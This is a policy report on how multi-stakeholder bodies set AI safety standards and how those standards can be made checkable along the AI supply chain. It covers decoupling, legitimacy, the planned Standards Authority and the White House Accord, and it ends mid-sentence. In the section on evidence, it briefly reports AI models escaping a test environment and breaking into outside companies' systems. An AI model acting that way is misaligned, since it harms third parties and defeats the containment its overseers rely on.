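# Setting AI safety standards among many parties, and checking whether suppliers and customers follow them

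## What these initiatives are, and who is in the AI supply chain

A multi-stakeholder initiative is a body in which companies and at least one other kind of party (government, civil society, academia or workers) jointly set or oversee norms. A norm is any stated rule of conduct, whether a broad principle, a public commitment or a technical standard. In AI, most of these norms concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and the companies that train them, usually called labs. These norms typically cover testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting it from theft and reporting accidents. Labs buy computing, data and some of their testing from other firms, and other firms turn the labs' models into products. A norm that covers only the labs therefore misses much of the conduct that creates risk.

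### The bodies that set norms

In an initiative, such as the Partnership on AI, parties other than companies share in the decisions. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. An industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum founded by leading labs, has only companies as members; it may consult others, but they do not decide. A formal standards organisation works through national standards associations and technical working groups, as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) did when it helped write a standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A government regulator acts under a statute and can bind firms without their agreement, as the European Commission's AI Office can under the EU's AI Act.

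Scholars disagree about what counts as a multi-stakeholder initiative. Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, include any arrangement that joins two of three parties: governments, corporations and civil society. De Bakker, Rasche and Ponte (2019), in *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability*, exclude business-led schemes in which other parties have little or no representation. They also exclude ISO's management standards because technical working groups write them. This stricter definition is more useful for judging an AI body, since almost any company that runs a scheme can say it consulted someone.

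Most initiatives issue soft law, rules that a firm adopts by choice and that governments generally do not enforce. A company that publicly accepts such rules is a signatory, and others then expect it to comply. According to Mena and Palazzo, a signatory that fails to comply usually faces public exposure or loses its certificate. Initiatives of this kind are common outside AI. De Bakker and colleagues cite a comparison of 45 that together regulated more than 9,000 companies in over 170 countries.

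The model took shape in forestry and clothing in the 1990s. At the 1992 UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed only on vague recommendations for forests, so non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and private firms launched the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies forests and the wood that comes from them. Mena and Palazzo recount that its founders decided to keep governments out. In clothing, Nike imposed a code of conduct on its direct suppliers, and companies, NGOs, unions and universities began the talks that led to the Fair Labor Association, which sets a code for factory conditions. Codes were hard to apply along the whole supply chain, because suppliers buy from other suppliers or subcontract work to them, and one factory may sew for several brands. A code was therefore easier to apply to the first factory than to that factory's own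 suppliers. No single government had authority over the whole chain. Repeated inspections by different buyers could exhaust suppliers, and small producers, for whom a Western standard was expensive, often tried to deceive the inspectors.

### Four kinds of norm

The kinds of norm differ in how much a firm has to do about a given risk, such as a new model helping somebody make a biological weapon.

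An AI safety principle might read "developers should prevent serious misuse of their models". A firm need only endorse it, and hardly any specific act would clearly breach it, so rivals with very different practices can all sign. The UN Global Compact, a set of general principles for business conduct, works this way. De Bakker and colleagues class it with the initiatives that firms join without being verified.

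In a public commitment, a firm promises in its own name to do something specific, such as testing every frontier model for biological misuse before release and publishing the results. Outsiders can then check whether the firm publishes them, but the firm still chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing.

A technical standard removes that choice. It might specify which tests to run, how many attempts the testers get, what records the firm keeps and what result is good enough. Many standards specify less. Mena and Palazzo report that the Forest Stewardship Council's standard concerns the condition of the forest, while that of its American rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, concentrates on the manager's responsibilities and procedures. ISO's standard for managing AI is also procedural. A lab could assign every responsibility and file every review that a procedural standard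 requires and still release a dangerous model.

Under a certification scheme, the firm must also be checked by an accredited body, meaning one whose competence a higher authority has recognised. This body examines the firm or its product against the standard and issues a certificate, which it can later withdraw. The firm usually pays for this. Companies tend not to distinguish between these kinds of initiative in their announcements, so a lab that "adopts a framework" may have done anything from endorsing a one-sentence statement to letting in an auditor.

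### The AI supply chain

Upstream suppliers provide the chips, computing, data, testing and software that a lab uses to produce a trained model. Chip makers are the furthest upstream. Nvidia designs many of the processors that labs use to train large models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install these chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. A company that sells AI chips or rents out the computers that hold them is called a compute provider. Other suppliers provide data, and many of them hire people to write, label and grade the examples a model learns from. Outside testers, some of them non-profits, test models for dangerous abilities, and software firms provide tools for training and running models.

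Several firms usually stand between the lab and the public. A model host runs the model on its computers and sells access to it. Cloud companies do this by agreement with the lab, but anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters others can download and run. An application builder adapts the model or builds it into a product, such as a program that drafts discharge letters for hospitals. The hospital that puts the program to use is the deployer, and the doctor who types into it is the user. The patient described in the letter may never have heard of the lab. Hosts, builders and deployers are all downstream firms.

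One company can have several of these roles. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models, hosts models from other labs and sells finished applications. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, builds products on them and owns part of OpenAI. When such a company signs a norm as a developer, the norm may not cover what it does as a provider of computing power, and an initiative that counts members by company will miss this gap.

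Most plans for spreading AI norms treat the lab as the lead firm, the company that adopts a norm and is supposed to spread it through its supply chain. Bartley, in *Transnational Corporations and Global Governance*, describes how companies in many industries push standards for safety, sustainability and human rights through their supply chains. Those lead firms are typically big brands that can take their orders elsewhere, whereas a lab may be smaller than its supplier. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, which are both larger than it is, own shares in it and sell competing models. It would probably have less leverage to make either of them submit to an audit than Nike has over a sewing factory.

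Joining an initiative could help a small buyer influence its suppliers. Mena and Palazzo note that the more of a supplier's customers belong to an initiative, the more often that supplier will hear the same request. Several labs asking a cloud company for the same safeguard would have more influence than one, though a cloud company with thousands of other customers might still refuse. Downstream, the lab is the seller and can cut off a customer who breaks its rules. It gives up that power if it releases the model's weights, because the customer then has a copy.

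### Decoupling

A firm that signs a norm may not do what the norm requires, and even if it does, this may not help. Organisation theorists treat both problems as forms of decoupling.

The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), who asked in *Institutionalized Organizations* why so many organisations have elaborate departments, policies and procedures that bear little relation to the daily work. They argued that an organisation gains legitimacy and resources by having the structures society regards as proper, whether or not these improve the work. Such structures often clash with practical demands, and enforcing them strictly or inspecting the work closely would only create a public record of the inconsistency. So the organisation keeps the structure, lets the work depart from it and avoids examining the results closely. They wrote that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," meaning that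 the hospital counts the activity and plays down the outcome.

Policy-practice decoupling occurs when a firm adopts a rule but does not carry it out. For example, a lab might announce that an internal safety team will examine every new model for three weeks before release. The lab sets up the team, appoints a head and gives it a page on the company's website. Then a rival moves its launch forward, so the lab gives the team only four days, and the team files its report after the model is already on sale.

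Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find the product hard to evaluate, and much less of it where customers can easily judge what they get. The safety of a frontier model is plainly hard to judge. They also expected overseers to go along with decoupling. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments often accept credentials at face value, because inspection implies distrust and may turn up something awkward. This can happen without anyone lying, and in their account many of the people involved work hard, out of sight, to make things work out.

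Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this familiar gap had drawn attention away from a more common and more consequential one, means-ends decoupling, in which a firm follows a rule but the rule does not achieve its purpose. Growing pressure for accountability pushes organisations to do what their policies require. A second lab might put the same 500 questions about dangerous viruses to every model before release and have an outside auditor confirm it. The questions test textbook recall, but the main danger is a model that can coach a novice through failed laboratory work, and none of the questions covers that. Bromley and Powell wrote that means-ends decoupling makes internal structures more complex, keeps the organisation constantly reforming itself, and diverts resources from its core goals.

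Getting firms to comply with a standard may make the standard less likely to achieve its goal. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, considered voluntary sustainability standards in fields where observers struggle to see what firms do, trace causes and measure results. To stop firms from merely pretending to comply, the designers of a standard write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But uniform rules don't suit varied and complicated circumstances, and they discourage firms from using their own judgement about the goal. Wijen suggested easing this problem by designing the key rules with the whole system in mind, getting firms to adopt the goal as their own, and making special versions for special settings. His argument is theoretical, and some of the studies of sustainability standards he cites found benefits while others found little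 or no effect. Still, AI safety testing closely fits his description of an opaque field, and a strict, uniform rule would produce signatories like the lab with the 500 questions.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to the vocabulary. They argued that a rule that fails to work is ineffective and needs a technical remedy, whereas policy-practice decoupling is about how organisations win and keep legitimacy. They also thought that Wijen's trade-off was too static, because critics can hold a company to a promise it does not yet keep, and its practice may then catch up. The difference in remedies is a reason for somebody running an initiative to keep both terms. Inspectors and penalties can deal with the lab that cut its review to four days. Inspectors would give the lab with the 500 questions a clean report, and only a better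 test would help there.

### Legitimacy

A regulator can point to a statute and, in a democracy, to the election behind it. An initiative usually has neither, so it depends on legitimacy, the acceptance of its right to set norms. Mena and Palazzo observe that this acceptance has to come both from the firms that are to follow the rules and from outsiders such as governments, activist groups and consumers. "Legitimacy" can also mean that a body deserves to be accepted, which is a separate judgement from whether people do accept it. *Beyond Black and White* (2024) deals with the confusion between these two meanings.

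Input legitimacy, one of the three grounds of legitimacy, depends on who takes part, and above all on whether the people a rule affects help make it. Having many participants is not enough to secure input legitimacy. Mena and Palazzo give the example of the EU Water Initiative, which aimed to bring water to sub-Saharan Africa and involved European participants but too few African ones.

Process legitimacy depends on whether participants can change the body's decisions and whether outsiders can find out how it reached them. In the Kimberley Process, which deals with the trade in conflict diamonds, companies and civil-society groups take part in consultations, but only governments decide on the rules.

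Output legitimacy depends on what the body achieves. Mena and Palazzo divide it into coverage (how many of the relevant firms the rules bind), efficacy (whether the rules fit the problem) and enforcement (whether firms follow them in practice). In these terms, policy-practice decoupling is a failure of enforcement, and means-ends decoupling is a failure of efficacy.

Mena and Palazzo use only two headings and put fair process under input. The separate heading comes from Schmidt (2010), who used the term "throughput" in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* for what happens between input and output. Adapting Lincoln's phrase, she described input as government by and of the people, output as government for the people, and throughput as consultation with the people. She was writing about the EU, but the distinction suits AI bodies well. An initiative that gave civil-society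 groups half the seats on its board would look excellent on input, even if a working group of company engineers made every real decision.

The grounds of legitimacy can conflict. Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues, in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, see a potential tension between input and output, because broad representation brings in organisations with very different interests. The Fair Labor Association faced this tension early, when the companies, NGOs, unions and universities negotiating its code could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and the unions and some of the NGOs left. Schmidt held that the three grounds can also strengthen one another, and the history of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative partly supports her. A trade association of American forest and paper companies founded the initiative, which at first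 let companies monitor themselves. After heavy criticism from NGOs, it opened up its decision-making, and from 2010 its standard required companies to publish their audit results. Mena and Palazzo estimate that it took about ten years to match the Forest Stewardship Council on input legitimacy, and by then it had become a credible competitor, at least in the United States. Independent third-party checks were still optional.

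## Deciding who takes part and who decides

Much of an AI safety body's legitimacy depends on choices its founders make before anyone drafts a standard. They choose the members, allocate votes, arrange funding, and decide who sees drafts and what role government plays. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now making these choices for a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Other AI bodies have made them very differently.

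### Membership

The narrowest option is to admit only the companies whose conduct the norms govern. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this when they founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, so a hospital, trade union or chip maker that trains no frontier model cannot join. Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's board. A small group can more easily share information that nobody wants to publish, such as a new way to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, and in 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange this kind of information.

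A convener can instead bring in the parties that a norm affects, as the Partnership on AI has done since Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in 2016. Outsiders notice harms that a lab's engineers miss, and the public has more reason to trust a norm that outsiders helped to write. But they slow the work down, and companies are unlikely to discuss an unfixed security hole in front of many campaign groups. A convener can therefore split the work, so that a few labs exchange security information among themselves while a wider body sets the norms.

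### Votes

The Partnership's founders promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members on its board. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, still resigned in October 2020. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also disagreed with the Partnership on policy, because it wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. Holding half the board seats did not let non-corporate members impose such a ban, since the Partnership's recommendations did not bind the companies that sold the technology.

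The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes, so companies cannot outvote the social and environmental chambers combined. No major AI body appears to have adopted this structure.

Formal standards organisations give the vote to countries. In the AI committee run jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, each participating national standards body has one vote. The national bodies also nominate the experts who write the text in working groups. A multinational company can therefore have employees in several delegations, and most of the experts need an employer who will pay for years of meetings. The European committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act works in a similar way. In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying,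 found that more than half of the committee members it identified came from companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten from civil society. European organisations for consumers, workers and small businesses may take part in the committee but cannot vote.

### Money

When Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US testing body in July 2026, he wrote that its funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". His reason, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), is that large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and first-rate technical staff. Few governments pay salaries that compete with those at AI labs.

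A large contributor can put pressure on the body by threatening to leave. If three founders paid equal shares, losing one would cost the body a third of its budget, and its director would know this when deciding whether to publish an embarrassing test result. Fixing fees several years ahead and having an independent board spend them would reduce this pressure but not remove it. The Partnership on AI gets money from foundations as well as companies, which also helps, although foundations have their own priorities and can stop giving.

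Public money paid for the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. But participants had to contribute their own time. A lab could assign a team of lawyers to each draft, while a small charity might have one person reading it in the evenings. A convener who wants small groups to have real influence should probably pay them.

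### Openness of drafts

The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the Code in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, among them labs, downstream firms, academics and civil-society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ran four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

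Published drafts let outsiders see what changes from one version to the next. When the third draft moved some risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to an optional one, civil-society groups could object in public before the text was final. However, the many participants did not take part on equal terms. The labs had their own workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that they would have to follow the Code, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave them privileged access.

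The Dumfries House Principles came out of confidential discussions run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations. The discussions followed a September 2026 meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. King Charles III invited AI executives to the meeting, which also included representatives of civil society and government, according to D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*. The foundation published the ten principles on December 4, less than three months after the meeting. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line that applies directly to the supply chain: "Developers and deployers should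 share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms."

Reports conflict on whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped to draft the Principles but that none has formally signed, and that the Principles have no enforcement and no reporting requirement. The best evidence is the publisher's own announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). It names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, but it lists no signatories and doesn't mention signing. In the announcement, George Osborne, who heads OpenAI for Countries, welcomes the Principles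 but does not commit to following them. The companies are therefore contributors, and critics cannot cite a signature if one of them breaks a principle.

Confidentiality may make it easier for executives to compromise, since no journalist is reporting on who conceded what. LaCasse reports that the King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". But without published drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone proposed a reporting requirement, or who had it removed.

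### The tie to government

A government can stay out of a body, sign its norms alongside companies, organise the drafting, or supervise a body that companies have to join. No government oversees the Frontier Model Forum. Governments and companies both signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a November 2026 declaration. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Canada, five other countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed it. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not back it. A government's signature makes a declaration more prominent, but BetaKit notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

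The EU Code is more firmly tied to law. It is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to a lab whether or not it signs. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and still has to show the AI Office by some other means that it complies. This removes much of the advantage of staying out, which a body without legal backing can't do. But the Code also depends on politics. A government that loses interest in AI safety, or turns against a particular company, can weaken a body it supervises or use it for other purposes.

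### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis proposed a new American body to test frontier models before labs released them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States.

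The labs at first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, which then stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both explanations could be true. According to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the White House told the three labs to find an industry consensus before the government became involved, which gives Meta a veto if consensus means that everyone must agree.

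The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had begun talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on September 12 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

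According to Stocktwits' summary of that report, the Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define what the labs' existing voluntary commitments require in practice. For example, two labs may both have promised to test for dangerous abilities, but one may mean a month of work by biologists and the other an automated quiz.

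Whether the Authority should also test models itself is still in dispute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the labs' working group think the Center lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the Authority to run further tests. The group has not decided how the Center and the Authority would divide the work.

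Membership is also unsettled. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to be in the first round. The three founders would therefore probably write the first rules for themselves. Meta and the others could come under the standards later, if their models became capable enough, and might then have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

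The list of possible leaders mixes political experience with technical knowledge. The working group has considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, for chief executive. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests labs' models. Both are experts, but Christiano would be advising on standards for a company whose foundation he helps to govern, and METR might need the auditor's qualification that the Authority would issue. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on the list.

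Some outlets reported in October that the Authority had launched, but no announcement from the three companies appears to confirm this. On November 30, OpenAI was still proposing "a starting point for shared AI safety standards" in the summary of *People must remain in control of the future*. As of early December 2026, the Authority is best treated as a plan.

The comparison with FINRA makes this plan look better than it is. US law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, which can fine its members, suspend them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA also has about 3,000 member firms, so it can survive a dispute with any one of them. People from outside the industry outnumber industry members on its board.

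The Authority would start with three large companies, no law requiring anyone to join, and no regulator above it. The labs had not set out any enforcement powers by late September, according to Stan. If the Authority told a founding company to delay a profitable model by two months, the company could refuse, resign and release the model the same week. The Authority could do little except say so in public. A small developer that thought the test thresholds favoured the founding companies would have nobody to appeal to. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later, which would partly solve both problems if it came with powers.

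### For and against leaving it to industry

Speed is the obvious argument for an industry-led body. Congress had moved slowly before the November elections, while labs release new models every few months. Three companies can agree on a common form for reporting accidents while a legislature is still holding hearings. But a body can also be quick because it has left out the difficult issues. The talks behind the Dumfries House Principles took under three months, compared with more than nine for the EU Code, but produced no test that a model could fail.

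The labs also have expertise that others can't easily match, since their staff have seen what unreleased models do and know which safeguards failed. This is a good reason to let them take part but a weaker reason to let them decide, because outsiders can acquire much of the same knowledge if they get access. In a September post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give third-party evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee. If the other labs did the same, they would no longer be the only experts, and a public body could rely on those evaluators.

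The opposing risk is capture, in which a body comes to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers who write a test will naturally start from the methods their own company uses, and their company will then pass. A threshold written this way can also keep competitors out. A test that costs several million dollars is a minor expense for Google but might put a start-up out of business, and a developer that has already let people download a model's weights cannot meet a requirement to be able to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Authority will become such a barrier, especially for open-source developers.

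In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Two months later, Cohere backed the Paris call, together with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere was willing to accept the same safety commitments as these rivals when governments also took part, which suggests that a different membership might win over at least some of the Authority's critics.

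Meta would not support a shared standards body. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for the safety of its own products, with no private or public body governing AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has taken a similar position and called predictions of human extinction irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Both men have commercial reasons to resist, since a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips and Meta competes with the three founders. They could still be right, because a company that answers for its own products can't blame a committee for its failures. But Huang also said in September, according to Freedom Bunker, that if labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Someone would have to judge whether the labs had failed, and they are badly placed to judge themselves.

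The last objection is that a voluntary body displaces law. Legislators may turn to other issues if they are told that the industry is already handling this one. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. More generally, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told 李 that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan described in 1977. The three founders say they also want public rules, and in September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards led by the United States. The labs also accepted safety commitments from the White House that month. If Congress takes up a bill, their response will show whether they support it or cite the Authority as a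 reason to wait.

The longest record on this question comes from outside AI. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives, examined 40 of them in fields such as clothing, farming, mining and internet privacy. It concluded that they had failed as a means of holding companies to account for human rights abuses. Few had members of the affected communities on their governing bodies. Their monitoring was too weak to detect abuses reliably, they offered victims little effective remedy, and there was little evidence that they protected people in practice. MSI Integrity still thought they could help companies and critics learn and build trust, as long as governments did not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

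Defenders of such initiatives can answer that the scant evidence of benefit doesn't show the schemes failed, since few had measured their effects. They can also argue that the schemes should be compared with what would have existed otherwise, which in many of these industries was no working regulation. And some schemes improve under criticism, as the Sustainable Forestry Initiative did over about ten years. These answers have some merit, but they don't rebut the findings about who sat on the boards and how weak the monitoring was, which the review could establish without measuring effects. Ten years is also a very long time in AI, so the Authority would have to get its structure roughly right at the start.

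### How the AI bodies compare on legitimacy

The EU Code has the strongest input legitimacy, because its drafting was open to almost every kind of organisation in the AI supply chain and to many outside it. The Partnership on AI gave non-companies a stronger formal position, with half the seats on its board, but its recommendations mattered less. The standards committees are open in principle, but in practice they favour those who can pay for the time. Contributors to the Dumfries House Principles were invited, and the announcement names six technology companies but no civil-society group. The Frontier Model Forum's input legitimacy is weak by design, and the Authority's will also be weak unless it gives votes to people from outside the labs. Patients whose doctors use AI systems have had no direct part in any of these efforts.

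Ranking by the legitimacy of the process gives a slightly different order. Standards committees have detailed rules for voting and handling objections, though much of their work is closed to the public. The Code's drafts were public, which partly makes up for the labs' private workshops. The Partnership lost some legitimacy when Access Now left, and there is almost no evidence that the Principles came from a legitimate process, since the talks were confidential. The Authority could still rank well with little effort by publishing its drafts, the votes on them and the reasons for each threshold.

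The tie to government matters most for output legitimacy. The AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code. The Forum includes Meta, so its coverage is in that respect wider than what the Authority plans for its first round, but it has no public regulator to compel a member that ignores its guidance. The Principles cover chip makers and cloud companies as well as labs, but contain no enforceable requirements. Whether any of these bodies' norms reduce the risks they address depends on what the norms require and whether anyone can tell when a company has broken them. A convener cannot ensure this efficacy by choosing the right members.

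## Writing a norm that can be checked

An outsider can tell whether a company has followed a norm only if the norm specifies six things: whom it binds, what they must do, what triggers the duty, what evidence they must keep, when each step is due, and who examines the evidence. Drafters often specify two or three of these and leave the rest to the companies. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* proposes a quick test for a rule, which is that a regulator should be able to use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices.

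### The six parts

A norm should specify which layer of the supply chain it binds. Suppose a program that drafts hospital letters puts one patient's diagnosis into another patient's letter. If the norm binds "the AI industry", the AI lab, the firm that built the program and the hospital can each argue that one of the others should have tested for this. A company with several roles needs a duty for each role, or it may comply only where that is cheapest.

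A norm should require an act that an inspector can observe, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet before a test. Drafters like the verbs "ensure" and "prevent", which describe results. If a lab's model has never broken into anything, the lab may have excellent controls or may have been lucky, and an inspector can't tell which from the result alone.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that anyone with the figures can apply. Developers of such models have extra duties. Without a threshold, harm can build up without ever obliging anyone to act. Just Security cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined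 adequate human review, so no number of mistakes obliged the authority to stop.

Evidence matters most when something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Soon after, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own security tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Anthropic could discover this because it had kept the transcripts. A lab that had deleted them would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer than Anthropic.

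A norm that requires a company to act needs a deadline, because without one nobody can show that the company is late. The drafter also has to decide when the time limit begins. If a company must report an accident within three days of discovering it, the company has a reason not to look very hard for accidents.

Finally, a norm has to require somebody to read the evidence. Otherwise, the first careful reader may be a judge, after people have been harmed. Just Security argues that when a law sets only general requirements, a company's own documents tend to define what those requirements mean in practice, and the first court cases are likely to refer to them.

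### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six technology executives signed the Accord, which some accounts call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on September 29, 2026. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

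The text fits on one page. It calls for four layers of control and audit at every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
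2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The same was true of the commitments that the Biden White House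 obtained from AI companies in 2023.

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by December 31, 2026, each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The softest commitment is that each company's board committee will meet to review compliance by the same date. The companies "will aim to" do this, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

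These dates make part of the Accord easy to check. On January 1, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is and where it has published its roadmap. But the Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The auditor might then have no standards to audit against for a month, because the minimum standards are not due until the end of January.

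Each company will write those standards itself. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets no common testing method and no common auditor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are "robust". The six companies could therefore each get a clean report against a different standard, and the company with the weakest standard would find it easiest to pass. The four layers also involve no publication. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

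The wording changed between September and December. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. Under the December statement, the company hires the auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models or checking the people who watch them. The Accord refers to models that access systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement says "unexpected", so a lab that expected its model to attack someone else's server would arguably comply. Presumably nobody meant this, but an auditor has to work from the words. The statement also says the controls should cover "critical areas", which nobody has defined, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

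The Accord's reach is also unclear. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that few companies train frontier models while many more deploy them, and that it is not yet known whether deployers will adopt the Accord. Nvidia signed, but none of the four layers covers chip sales. The cloud companies Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

AP reports that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what the Accord requires. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed much. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and it could become one if the standards due in January are public and specific.

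### One clause, rewritten

The clause that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" has a sensible aim and almost none of the six parts. The two versions below are illustrations. Nobody has adopted them, and the numbers in them are open to argument. For a lab, the clause might read:

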